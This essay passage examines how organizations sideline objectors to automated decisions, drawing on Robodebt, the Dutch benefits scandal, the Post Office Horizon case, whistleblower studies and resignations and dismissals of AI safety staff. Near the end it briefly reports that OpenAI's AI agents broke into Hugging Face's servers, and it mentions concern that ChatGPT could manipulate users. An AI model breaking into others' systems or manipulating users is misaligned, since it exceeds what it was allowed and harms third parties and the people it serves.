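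An organization can also end up with fewer skeptics by not hiring them. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce software company Shopify, has called AI use a baseline expectation. In a 2025 memo, he told staff that performance reviews would include questions about it, and that teams asking for more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture had told senior staff they would need to use its AI tools regularly to be promoted to leadership roles.

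In the long run, as the formula for recruits showed, the mix of people an organization hires matters as much as who leaves. Suppose 20% of applicants to the larger benefits agency are skeptics. Interviewers ask about enthusiasm for AI and accept a quarter of the skeptics but half of the other applicants. For every 100 applicants, they hire 5 skeptics and 40 others, so skeptics make up 11% of recruits. If everyone leaves at the same rate, the skeptics' share of the staff will drift towards 11% without the agency dismissing any objectors. It could fall further if the job advertisement deters skeptics from applying.

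Promotion affects fewer people, but it can affect how an organization treats objections. Where supervisors must approve overrides, promoting only the keenest users of AI means that someone who favors the system reviews every override. That supervisor may understand the system better than a skeptic would and recognize more of its faults. But staff who have seen who gets promoted may be less willing to raise those faults.

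The case for these criteria is that people learn a tool's weaknesses by using it, which may be why experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupted it more often than new ones did. If frequent users catch more errors, hiring them could strengthen oversight. An employer would do better to test for this ability directly, by giving applicants AI output with known errors and seeing which ones they find. Skeptics could do well on that test, while it would screen out enthusiasts who accept everything the AI produces.

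Counting use also encourages people to pretend, as they did at the telecoms company. Osmonbekov cites a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association in which 37% of workers worried about falling behind colleagues if they didn't use AI. An employee who needs a high usage figure for promotion can run the tool, ignore the answer and do the work herself. Her employer would then record her as an enthusiast and credit the tool with her results.

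### What a comparison of dismissal rates would need

Nobody knows whether objectors are more likely to be dismissed than their colleagues, because no study has followed both groups. News reports can't settle this, because they cover the objectors an employer fired and rarely those it kept. Ten reported dismissals would be alarming if there had been 20 objectors, but not if there had been 20,000. The lack of a study isn't evidence that the risks are equal, since employers hold the records and have little reason to publish them.

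A researcher would need to identify objectors before any cuts, using their overrides of the system and confidential interviews, because a manager who has just dismissed someone may remember him as more difficult than he was. The organization would also need to be fairly large. If 20% of objectors and 10% of comparable colleagues lost their jobs over the period, the researcher would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The premise also requires that the gap widened after the system arrived, and showing that would take more people.

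Researchers would normally compare Ruth with colleagues whose performance is similar, so that they don't mistake the dismissal of weak staff for the dismissal of objectors. But overriding the model slows her down. If researchers compared her only with colleagues who finish equally few claims, they might find no difference in dismissal rates, even if she fell behind because of her overrides. Matching staff on performance records from before the model arrived would avoid this problem.

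## Objectors who stay but lose influence

Ruth could keep her job and still lose her say over the farm workers' claims, for example if her manager thanked her for her concerns and did nothing about them. A comparison of dismissal rates would not show this. The best-documented example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from several hundred thousand current and former welfare claimants between July 2015 and November 2019. Government lawyers had doubted its legality before it began.

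The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, traced what happened to many of the objections. Two other inquiries examined whether particular officials had broken the public service's code of conduct or acted corruptly.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned each fortnight. Robodebt instead used the annual earnings that employers reported to the tax office. Its software divided them evenly over the period the employer gave, often a whole year, and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income. Officials called this income averaging.

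Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of $26,000, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares that she is earning nothing. Averaging spreads the $26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she was out of work. That income would have entitled her to only $50, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850. A 10% penalty brings the demand to $6,435, although she owes nothing.

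Michigan's MiDAS made much the same mistake with Kevin Grifka's earnings. Averaging gives the right answer only when pay is steady. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) argued that an averaged figure is no evidence of a debt, except in the rare case of a single job at a constant rate. The department that ran the scheme had reason to know this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the Royal Commission's findings, the department's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff worked out by hand.

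Robodebt applied a simple rule and used no machine learning, but it had the authority of an AI decision-maker because a debt followed by default unless somebody, usually the claimant, intervened. The Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes what changed. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year. They looked for an innocent explanation, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme called for 866,857 reviews covering three tax years, about 14 times as many for each year, with as little staff involvement as possible. Its designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

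In pilots in 2015, about 60% of the people contacted did not reply, and some letters went to addresses that were years out of date. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of everyone who had been through the online system.

### The lawyers who objected first

Human Services paid welfare benefits and devised Robodebt, while Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. Officials in both departments raised doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists officials who did so, beginning with Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services. She worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director, Jason Ryman, agreed but felt he had no time to stop.

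In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. David Mason, a policy official there, called the proposal flawed for the same reason. LSJ notes that there is no evidence this advice reached Human Services at the time, so the objection may have failed at first only because Human Services hadn't heard it.

In January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services its concerns in writing. Mark Withnell, the general manager in charge of the proposal there, passed them to two colleagues in an email marked "DO NOT FORWARD." Neither colleague gave a sensible answer to the legal concern. According to the Attorney-General's Department, Withnell then removed every mention of averaging from a draft briefing for ministers. The version that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, signed in February still said the plan would need new legislation.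 The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on March 25 said the plan would not change how the department assessed income.

Social Services could have protested at this point but did not. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. If so, the objectors kept their posts and their place in the discussion, but stopped objecting because they thought they had won. The Royal Commission accepted that one of them, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not know that averaging would go ahead. But it thought she had avoided asking too closely how the scheme could work without averaging, because Human Services was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal.

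### Colleen Taylor's emails

Staff who handled the cases could see the problem in the files. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016 that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists." She then took the matter to her director.

A year later Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, emailed all staff to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong, and wrote back that Campbell was being misled and described what had changed. The Canberra Times reports that Taylor then met senior officials, who assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

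Taylor had more access than most objectors get. She reached the head of her department and got a meeting. But nobody had a duty to answer her, and laws that protect whistleblowers from reprisals would not have created one. An administrator who looked only at the record of complaints could reasonably have concluded that the department had dealt with hers.

Senior managers knew some of what she was telling them. According to The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022), Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she knew averaging was being applied to more people than intended.

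Other front-line staff gave similar accounts. Johnson (2023) describes submissions from employees who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The employees stayed anonymous because they feared repercussions. Melissa Donnelly of the main public service union told The Canberra Times that managers had ignored and silenced staff who complained, and had threatened some of them.

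These accounts are weaker evidence than Taylor's emails, which were written at the time. By 2023 the scheme was a national disgrace, and people may remember opposing it more than they did. The submissions also don't show how many staff thought the scheme was fine. But the code-of-conduct inquiry gives the accounts some support. SBS reports that the inquiry found 12 breaches by Campbell, one of which concerned a culture that kept people from raising problems.

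### Misleading the Ombudsman

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry that could have ended the scheme. Officials from the Department of Social Services met his staff on January 16 and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. Two days later the department asked one of its lawyers, Anne Pulford, for a new opinion.

Pulford, who had helped write the 2014 advice, now wrote that the department could rely on averaging as a last resort if a claimant had been given a chance to provide better information and hadn't. The Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong, that she most likely knew it was wrong, and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

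When the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging, Social Services sent only the new opinion. The Royal Commission found that Wilson, who had raised concerns herself in 2015, decided to withhold the old one. Meanwhile, the Ombudsman's office had obtained the briefing that Morrison signed, which referred to new legislation, and it asked again. Social Services then sent both opinions and said Human Services had addressed its concerns by changing the scheme to let claimants correct the tax data, but the plan had included that opportunity from the beginning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct.

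Wilson and Pulford had both questioned averaging and still worked at Social Services two years later, so a staff list would have shown no loss of objectors. Their earlier doubts may even have made it harder for them to be honest, because a person who drops a sound objection can have a reason to hide that she made it. To tell the Ombudsman the whole story, Wilson would have had to explain why her department had accepted an assurance in 2015 and never checked it.

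The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report against anyone who said otherwise. In 2019 his draft of a follow-up report included a section questioning the scheme's legality. He removed the section after Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain." The Royal Commission found her statement misleading.

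Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to benefit decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases without appealing and kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so few people outside the government knew about them. The department also paid the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to examine the scheme but never took delivery of its critical report, according to Tasmanian Times.

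Outside bodies are supposed to compensate for silence inside an organization, but the Ombudsman depended on the departments for his information. Suppose internal objectors and an outside inspector would each catch half of all serious faults. Together they catch three quarters if they work independently, but half if the inspector relies on the organization's reports and those cover only the faults its objectors have forced it to admit.

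### An opinion that stayed in draft

Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted since early 2017 that averaging was lawful. Her doubts grew in April 2018, when Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published an article arguing that the debts had no legal basis. Her department refused her request to seek outside advice. That July, Allyson Essex, a more senior colleague who had come to share her doubts, arranged for the advice.

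The law firm Clayton Utz sent its draft opinion on August 14, 2018, advising that the law did not permit this kind of averaging. In September, after Lumley prompted an acting manager to raise the matter, Essex agreed that the minister should be briefed, but nothing happened. Lumley put together a folder of all the legal opinions with a chronology, gave it to Essex, and in December emailed her own director to ask what had become of the advice. The department paid the firm's invoice but never asked it to finalize the opinion. Averaging continued for 15 months after the draft arrived.

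Senior officials couldn't count on an answer either. In January 2017, while Campbell was away, the acting head of Human Services asked his lawyers whether averaging was legal. The Royal Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on the reply because she was worried the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. This was among the matters referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

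The scheme ended after two claimants took the government to court. In September 2019 the solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser, reached essentially the same conclusion as the Social Services lawyers had in 2014. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### Automation, politics and management

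Most of this could have happened without a computer. The lawyers lost the argument in early 2015, before the system existed. Staff were still applying averages by hand when Taylor first complained, because the online version did not start until July 2016. In 2017 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before any debt was calculated from an average. Yet from mid-2017 until the scheme ended, between 52% and 66% of debts each year still involved averaging. The manual step did not make objections effective again, because the person doing it had no more right to refuse than Taylor had.

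Automation made the lawyers' advice more expensive to follow. The government expected the budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme. That required hundreds of thousands of reviews, far more than staff could do by collecting payslips. Averaging let the software finish a case without evidence. To follow the lawyers' advice, Human Services would have had to put staff back on each file or ask Parliament to change the law retrospectively, and either would have threatened the savings.

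The inquiries disagree about how far the pressure came from politicians. The Royal Commission held that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he failed to ask why a proposal that had needed legislation in February no longer needed it in March. It thought that officials withheld full advice partly because he had made clear what he wanted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not accept that he should have noticed. His portfolio had submitted 51 proposals for that budget, and he was entitled to rely on his departments. It also accepted that he never told officials he wanted to avoid legislation. It attributed Withnell's conduct mainly to other causes:

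- the compliance branch's ignorance of social security law
- its failure to involve the department's own lawyers properly
- an unrealistic timetable
- unreasonable pressure from Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services

The two inquiries disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The anti-corruption body looked for dishonesty by six named people and cleared four, including Morrison and Campbell, but it agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of how the departments had run the scheme. Officials who are eager to guess what a minister would like can do something improper without being asked. In *Robodebt and the limits of learning*, Casey and Maley (2025) call this over-responsiveness to ministers and consider it the fundamental cause of the crisis, including the dismissal of junior staff's warnings.

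The Australian Public Service Commission, which ran the code-of-conduct inquiry, also put culture and leadership first. It found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code 97 times. Four still worked for the public service, and their penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion.

Politics and management therefore explain most of the suppression, while automation helps explain why so much money depended on it. This case fits poorly with the premise that objectors lose influence because a system has gained authority, since officials pushed the objectors aside so that the system could gain authority. Scandals also can't show how often objectors are sidelined, just as news reports can't show how often they are dismissed, because royal commissions don't investigate schemes that departments dropped on their lawyers' advice.

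### The Palmen memo

A Dutch lawyer's warning also had little effect. For years, the Dutch tax authority's benefits office demanded that thousands of parents repay all their childcare benefit, often over small errors or because they could not prove they had paid their own share of the costs. In 2014 it stopped payments to around 300 parents who used the same childminding agency, without establishing that each had done something wrong.

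Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser at the office, examined the affair in March 2017, after the country's highest administrative court ruled against the office in one parent's case. She wrote in a memo that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice. Palmen later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had stopped involving her in the matter.

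The government did not agree to compensate those parents until late 2019, and the memo became public only in the autumn of 2020. The inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that December, and the government resigned a month later. Palmen entered politics and in December 2024 became the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

Palmen's memo was about a fraud team that had treated a whole group of parents as suspects because of the agency they used. Many accounts of the scandal instead blame the benefits office's self-learning model, which scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model influenced which parents were checked. It didn't determine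 how much they had to repay, because the office reclaimed the entire benefit under a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. The model also had nothing to do with how managers handled the memo.

The Dutch case is good evidence that an organization can sideline a lawyer who turns out to be right, but not that AI was the reason. The memo would be the same kind of example even if the office had worked entirely on paper.

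### When discretion moves to the designers

Automation affects influence more directly when it changes who makes the decisions. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. In what they call a street-level bureaucracy, an official deals with a person and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official enters the facts into a computer, which guides the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff answer questions, deal with complaints or maintain the system. Discretion passes to the people who design the system and turn the law into code.

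Ruth works at a screen, where she can approve a farm worker's claim. If her office moved to the third arrangement, she could only report that the model treats farm workers badly. To be convincing, she would need figures for many claims, and someone with the authority to change the model would have to read them.

Robodebt shows what can go wrong when designers and objectors are different people. Before the scheme, a compliance officer who doubted a debt could contact the employer. Under the scheme, officials in the compliance branch made the decisive choice, which was to use the averaging rule. They were not lawyers, and they misread the legal provision they thought allowed it.

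This shift can also make an objection more powerful. If Ruth persuades the technician to correct the scores for seasonal income, every farm worker benefits, including those whose files go to her colleagues. A rule also treats similar people alike, which Ruth and her colleagues do not. Her influence shrinks only if the people who see the cases have no way to reach the people who write the rules. The Royal Commission addressed this by calling for genuine consultation with front-line staff when an agency designs a new program, better ways for them to give feedback afterwards, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

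### Loan officers who could only pass on the answer

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied loan consultants at a bank that had given lending decisions to an AI system. The consultants had once assessed applicants themselves. Now they entered the customer's details and passed on the system's answer, which they could not change. They also didn't know how the system had reached it, so they could not explain a refusal to the customer. The same researchers had written about such effects in *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (2020).

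These consultants kept their jobs after the change, unlike the account managers at the telecoms company. Their reactions varied. The system took over the part of the work that had required experienced consultants' expertise, and it allowed less experienced people to handle loans. The research is about how employees saw their roles, so it does not show whether the bank's lending got better or worse.

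The bank took the same power from every consultant, whatever they thought of the system. Such a rule can still filter out objections, because it has more effect on people who used the power often. If the county abolished overrides, Ruth would lose 40 of the 112 her office makes each month, or 36%, though she is only a tenth of its staff. A caseworker who always agreed with the model would lose a power she never used.

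The lack of explanations may matter more in the long run. Ruth suspects the model because she can compare its scores with what she knows about seasonal work. A consultant who sees only "approved" or "refused" has less information to judge by, so she may form a bad objection or none at all.

### What each objector lost

The table compares what these objectors lost, which could be access to the people in charge, information about the decision, or the power to stop it.

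| Objector | Access | Information | Power to stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Services officials, 2015 | Kept | Lost, when Withnell told them there would be no averaging | Could only advise |
| Colleen Taylor, 2016–17 | Kept, and met senior officials | Kept, from her case files | Lost, when averaging replaced officers' own checks |
| Kristin Lumley, 2018 | Kept, through her managers | Kept | Could only advise |
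| Sandra Palmen, 2017 | Lost, after her memo | Probably lost, once managers stopped involving her | Could only advise |
| Loan consultants | Unknown | Lost, because they could not see the reasons | Lost |

None of these objectors could stop the decision by the time they objected. The lawyers and policy officials never had that power, so their managers only had to avoid replying and had no need to punish them or take anything away. An organization can protect its objectors' jobs, and even give them meetings with its leaders, and still ignore all of them.

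No inquiry measured whether objectors lost influence faster than colleagues who supported these systems. Pulford's two opinions come closest to a fair comparison, because she worked on both for the same department and on the same question. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice, Social Services sent the opinion that supported averaging and held back the one that opposed it. Her expertise can't explain the difference, and the opposing opinion was correct. This is a single pair of documents, but it is direct evidence that an opinion's conclusion determined who received it.

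To address this kind of silence, the Royal Commission proposed that within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should either have it finalized or record why it decided not to. Under that rule, Social Services would have had to do one or the other with the Clayton Utz draft by mid-November 2018, a year before the government stopped averaging. Officials could still have left the advice in draft, but one of them would have had to write down why. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government had implemented most of the recommendations on legal advice by February 2026.

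Changing how managers respond to bad news is harder. Casey and Maley used freedom of information requests to find out what the leaders of 113 agencies had told their staff about Robodebt. In the six months after the Royal Commission reported, more than a quarter of public servants received no message from their leaders about what had gone wrong. Some of the messages leaders sent denied that their agency had any cultural problem.

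## Resignation, silence and whistleblowing

The Royal Commission's proposed rule on draft legal advice would have helped Kristin Lumley because she kept asking, but it would not help an objector who has resigned or given up. Organizations seldom keep good records of either, because a resignation letter rarely gives the whole reason for leaving and a caseworker who decides not to complain leaves no record.

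### Wanting to leave and actually leaving

Most research on whether AI drives staff away measures whether people say they want to leave. CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise?* describes three online experiments in which nearly 700 participants imagined that an AI system or a human manager was deciding on their promotion or performance review. Those who imagined the AI felt less committed to the employer and more inclined to quit and to retaliate. The researchers attribute this to feeling treated like a part in a machine. The effect was stronger when the imagined company had a collaborative, family-like culture than when its culture focused mainly on results.

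Nobody in these experiments had a job to quit, and even in real jobs, people's intentions only loosely predict whether they leave. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.38 between intending to quit and quitting, which means that differences in intention accounted for only about 14% of the variation in who left.

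The experiments also concern AI that judges the employee, whereas Ruth's model judges claimants. She might be happy to let software set her pay and still dispute its scores for farm workers. Other surveys measure the fear of being replaced. *Smart Technology, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics, and Algorithms* (Brougham and Haar, 2018), a survey of 120 employees in New Zealand, found that those who thought such technology could take over their work were more likely to want to leave. An employee can fear being replaced because the technology works well.

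Evidence on actual departures is scarcer, and some of it suggests the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received a tool that suggested replies. Agents who had the tool were less likely to quit, and the difference was mainly among newer agents. The researchers are less sure of this than of their productivity findings, because the company could give the tool only to agents who had not already left. Agents could also ignore the suggestions, so the tool was not an AI decision-maker. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI at work makes people leave. Departures could also have risen among agents who objected to the tool while falling overall, but nobody recorded who objected.

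### Why staff stop speaking

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken try to explain why employees who know about a problem so often say nothing to their superiors. They treat silence as a property of the whole organization, in which most people withhold what they know, and trace it to managers. Managers who dislike negative feedback may also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers tend to centralize decisions, set up few ways for staff to report problems and react badly to the reports they get. Staff compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and pointless.

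The paper is theoretical, but the same researchers and Patricia Hewlin later tested part of it by interviewing 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Of these employees, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The sample is small, and someone who has kept quiet once may speak up at other times.

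Danger and pointlessness need different remedies. Suppose a caseworker complains about the scoring model only when

πV > c + r

Here π is the chance that managers will act on her complaint, V is the value she puts on their fixing the fault, c is the effort of complaining, and r is the punishment she expects, allowing for how likely it is. If V is 100, c is 2 and r is 5, a 10% chance of success is enough, because the expected benefit is 10 and the effort and expected punishment add up to 7. If managers ignored her last few complaints, she may put the chance at 1%, which reduces the expected benefit to 1. She would then keep quiet even if the county abolished every punishment, because the effort of 2 would still outweigh the benefit.

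Some staff feel safe raising concerns but doubt that their organization will act. In the 2023 staff survey of England's National Health Service, about 71% of respondents said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only about 57% were confident that their organization would address them. At least 14% therefore felt secure without that confidence. Colleen Taylor was in much the same position in Australia when she retired.

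### What happens to whistleblowers

The best-known figures on retaliation come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the financial regulator or the auditors did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

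That percentage comes from a few dozen people at most, all of whom had exposed something big enough to become public. Like news reports of dismissals, the sample leaves out the cases that managers handled well. Suppose 1,000 employees each report wrongdoing, managers deal with 900 reports without reprisals, and the other 100 become scandals in which 82 of the employees who reported suffer reprisals. The risk of reprisal would be 8.2% among everyone who reported, but a researcher who studied only the scandals would put it at 82%. The sample also leaves out people whose employers punished them and kept the fraud secret, so the true risk could be higher than this example suggests.

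General surveys include ordinary reports of misconduct, but their results depend on what respondents count as retaliation. In a 2017 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit research group, 44% of American employees who said they had reported misconduct also said they had suffered retaliation. In 2020, 79% said so. Workplaces probably didn't change that much in three years, so part of the rise may come from the survey itself. Such surveys also miss people who have left the workforce.

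Neither kind of evidence covers people who say a system is mistaken. An employee who reports fraud accuses somebody of a crime, while Ruth says only that a model misreads seasonal income. Her manager has less to fear from her, which may make reprisals less likely, but he also has less reason to take her seriously.

Dyck and colleagues found that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where employees who expose fraud against the government can often claim part of the money recovered, employees brought 41% of frauds to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Such a reward can outweigh the punishment an employee expects for speaking up. No such reward exists for reporting that an agency has wrongly refused somebody housing support.

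### Disputing the Post Office's computer

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal is closer to Ruth's situation because the people involved disputed a computer's figures. Horizon was an accounting system built by Fujitsu, and it contained no AI. From 1999, the Post Office installed it in branches across the country, most of them run by independent contractors called sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay it. The software had no option for disputing the figure, so the debt remained unless the sub-postmaster persuaded someone at the Post Office that it was wrong.

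Faults in Horizon created some of these shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters and branch staff in cases that relied on its data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Others lost their branches, their savings or both. In 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. Parliament overturned most of the convictions by law in 2024.

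Many sub-postmasters later testified that when they called the helpline, the staff said nobody else was having trouble. Besides discouraging callers, a false answer of this kind could make a careful person doubt a sound objection. Suppose a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall thinks it equally likely that the software is faulty or that someone in her branch has made a mistake. Suppose also that the chance that other branches have complained is 95% if the software is faulty and 10% if it is sound. She should then put the probability of a fault at about 90% if she learns that others have complained, but at about 5% if she believes the helpline's claim that nobody has.

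The Post Office had information that would have supported a different answer. Notes of a 2010 meeting with Fujitsu describe a fault then affecting about 40 branches. The participants worried that if the fault became widely known, branches would lose confidence in Horizon, and that it could affect legal cases in which people disputed the system's data.

People who objected openly suffered for it. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno, Wales, refused to accept liability for shortfalls he could not investigate, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. An internal document later described him as dismissed because he "became unmanageable". Few other cases have such direct written evidence that an organization removed someone for objecting. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his losses. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000 and won, and £321,000 in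 legal costs bankrupted him.

Hiding a disagreement could be worse than voicing it. Jo Hamilton watched a shortfall double as she followed the helpline's instructions. She signed accounts she knew did not balance because otherwise she couldn't open her branch the next day. In 2008 she pleaded guilty to false accounting. Bates had refused to sign such accounts, so he lost his branch but never faced prosecution. Nobody knows how many sub-postmasters quietly paid false shortfalls and kept their branches, so the case doesn't show whether objectors as a group fared worse than those who kept quiet.

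The isolation ended when sub-postmasters found one another. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, and Bates helped found a campaign group that year. Richard Roll, who had worked on Horizon at Fujitsu until 2004, supplied some of the most important technical evidence. He told the BBC in 2015 that engineers could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied, and then testified in the case before Fraser. An objector who leaves can still correct an organization's mistakes, though in this case it took more than a decade.

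### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can make that kind of disclosure expensive. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign even though he expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

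OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then released former employees from their promise not to criticize the company, except where the promise bound both sides. Even if Altman's account is true, the threat to take back shares could still have worked, because an employee deciding whether to talk to a reporter could not know that the company would not carry it out. The agreement also affected critics most, because employees who had no criticism to make gave up little by signing it.

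That August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research about its risks. A loss of nearly half is large, but he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving, and the loss is more significant if other teams kept most of their people.

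A leader's departure can also lead an organization to dissolve the team. The Next Web reports that OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when Miles Brundage resigned. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave several reasons for leaving, including that he expected to be more effective outside the company. OpenAI may already have been losing interest in the teams' work, which would partly explain the departures.

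### The resignations of 2026

More people left AI companies in 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned in February over the company's plans for advertising and the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, left the same week without saying exactly why. By August, OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A list of departures doesn't show who left because they objected and who left for a better job.

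Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*), but he expected the pressure to race would eventually force it to.

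David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. When he left in October, he argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that they rushed from one launch to the next with too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His main criticism was that OpenAI looks for and fixes problems after release, which he said guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

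These people objected to how companies develop and sell AI, not to the decisions of a system already in use. None of them resigned because a model had wrongly refused someone's claim and a manager had told them to let the refusal stand. Ruth could reject everything Coxon believes about extinction and still be right about farm workers. The resignations are therefore direct evidence about dissent inside AI companies and, at most, an analogy for dissent in a benefits office.

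### Three dismissals and what colleagues learned from them

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. All three denied the accusation in an open letter.

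Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for reading an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

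OpenAI said that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. It did not tell reporters which policies the researchers had broken. No outside body is known to have tested either account. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them, and safety researchers have no special right to break the rules.

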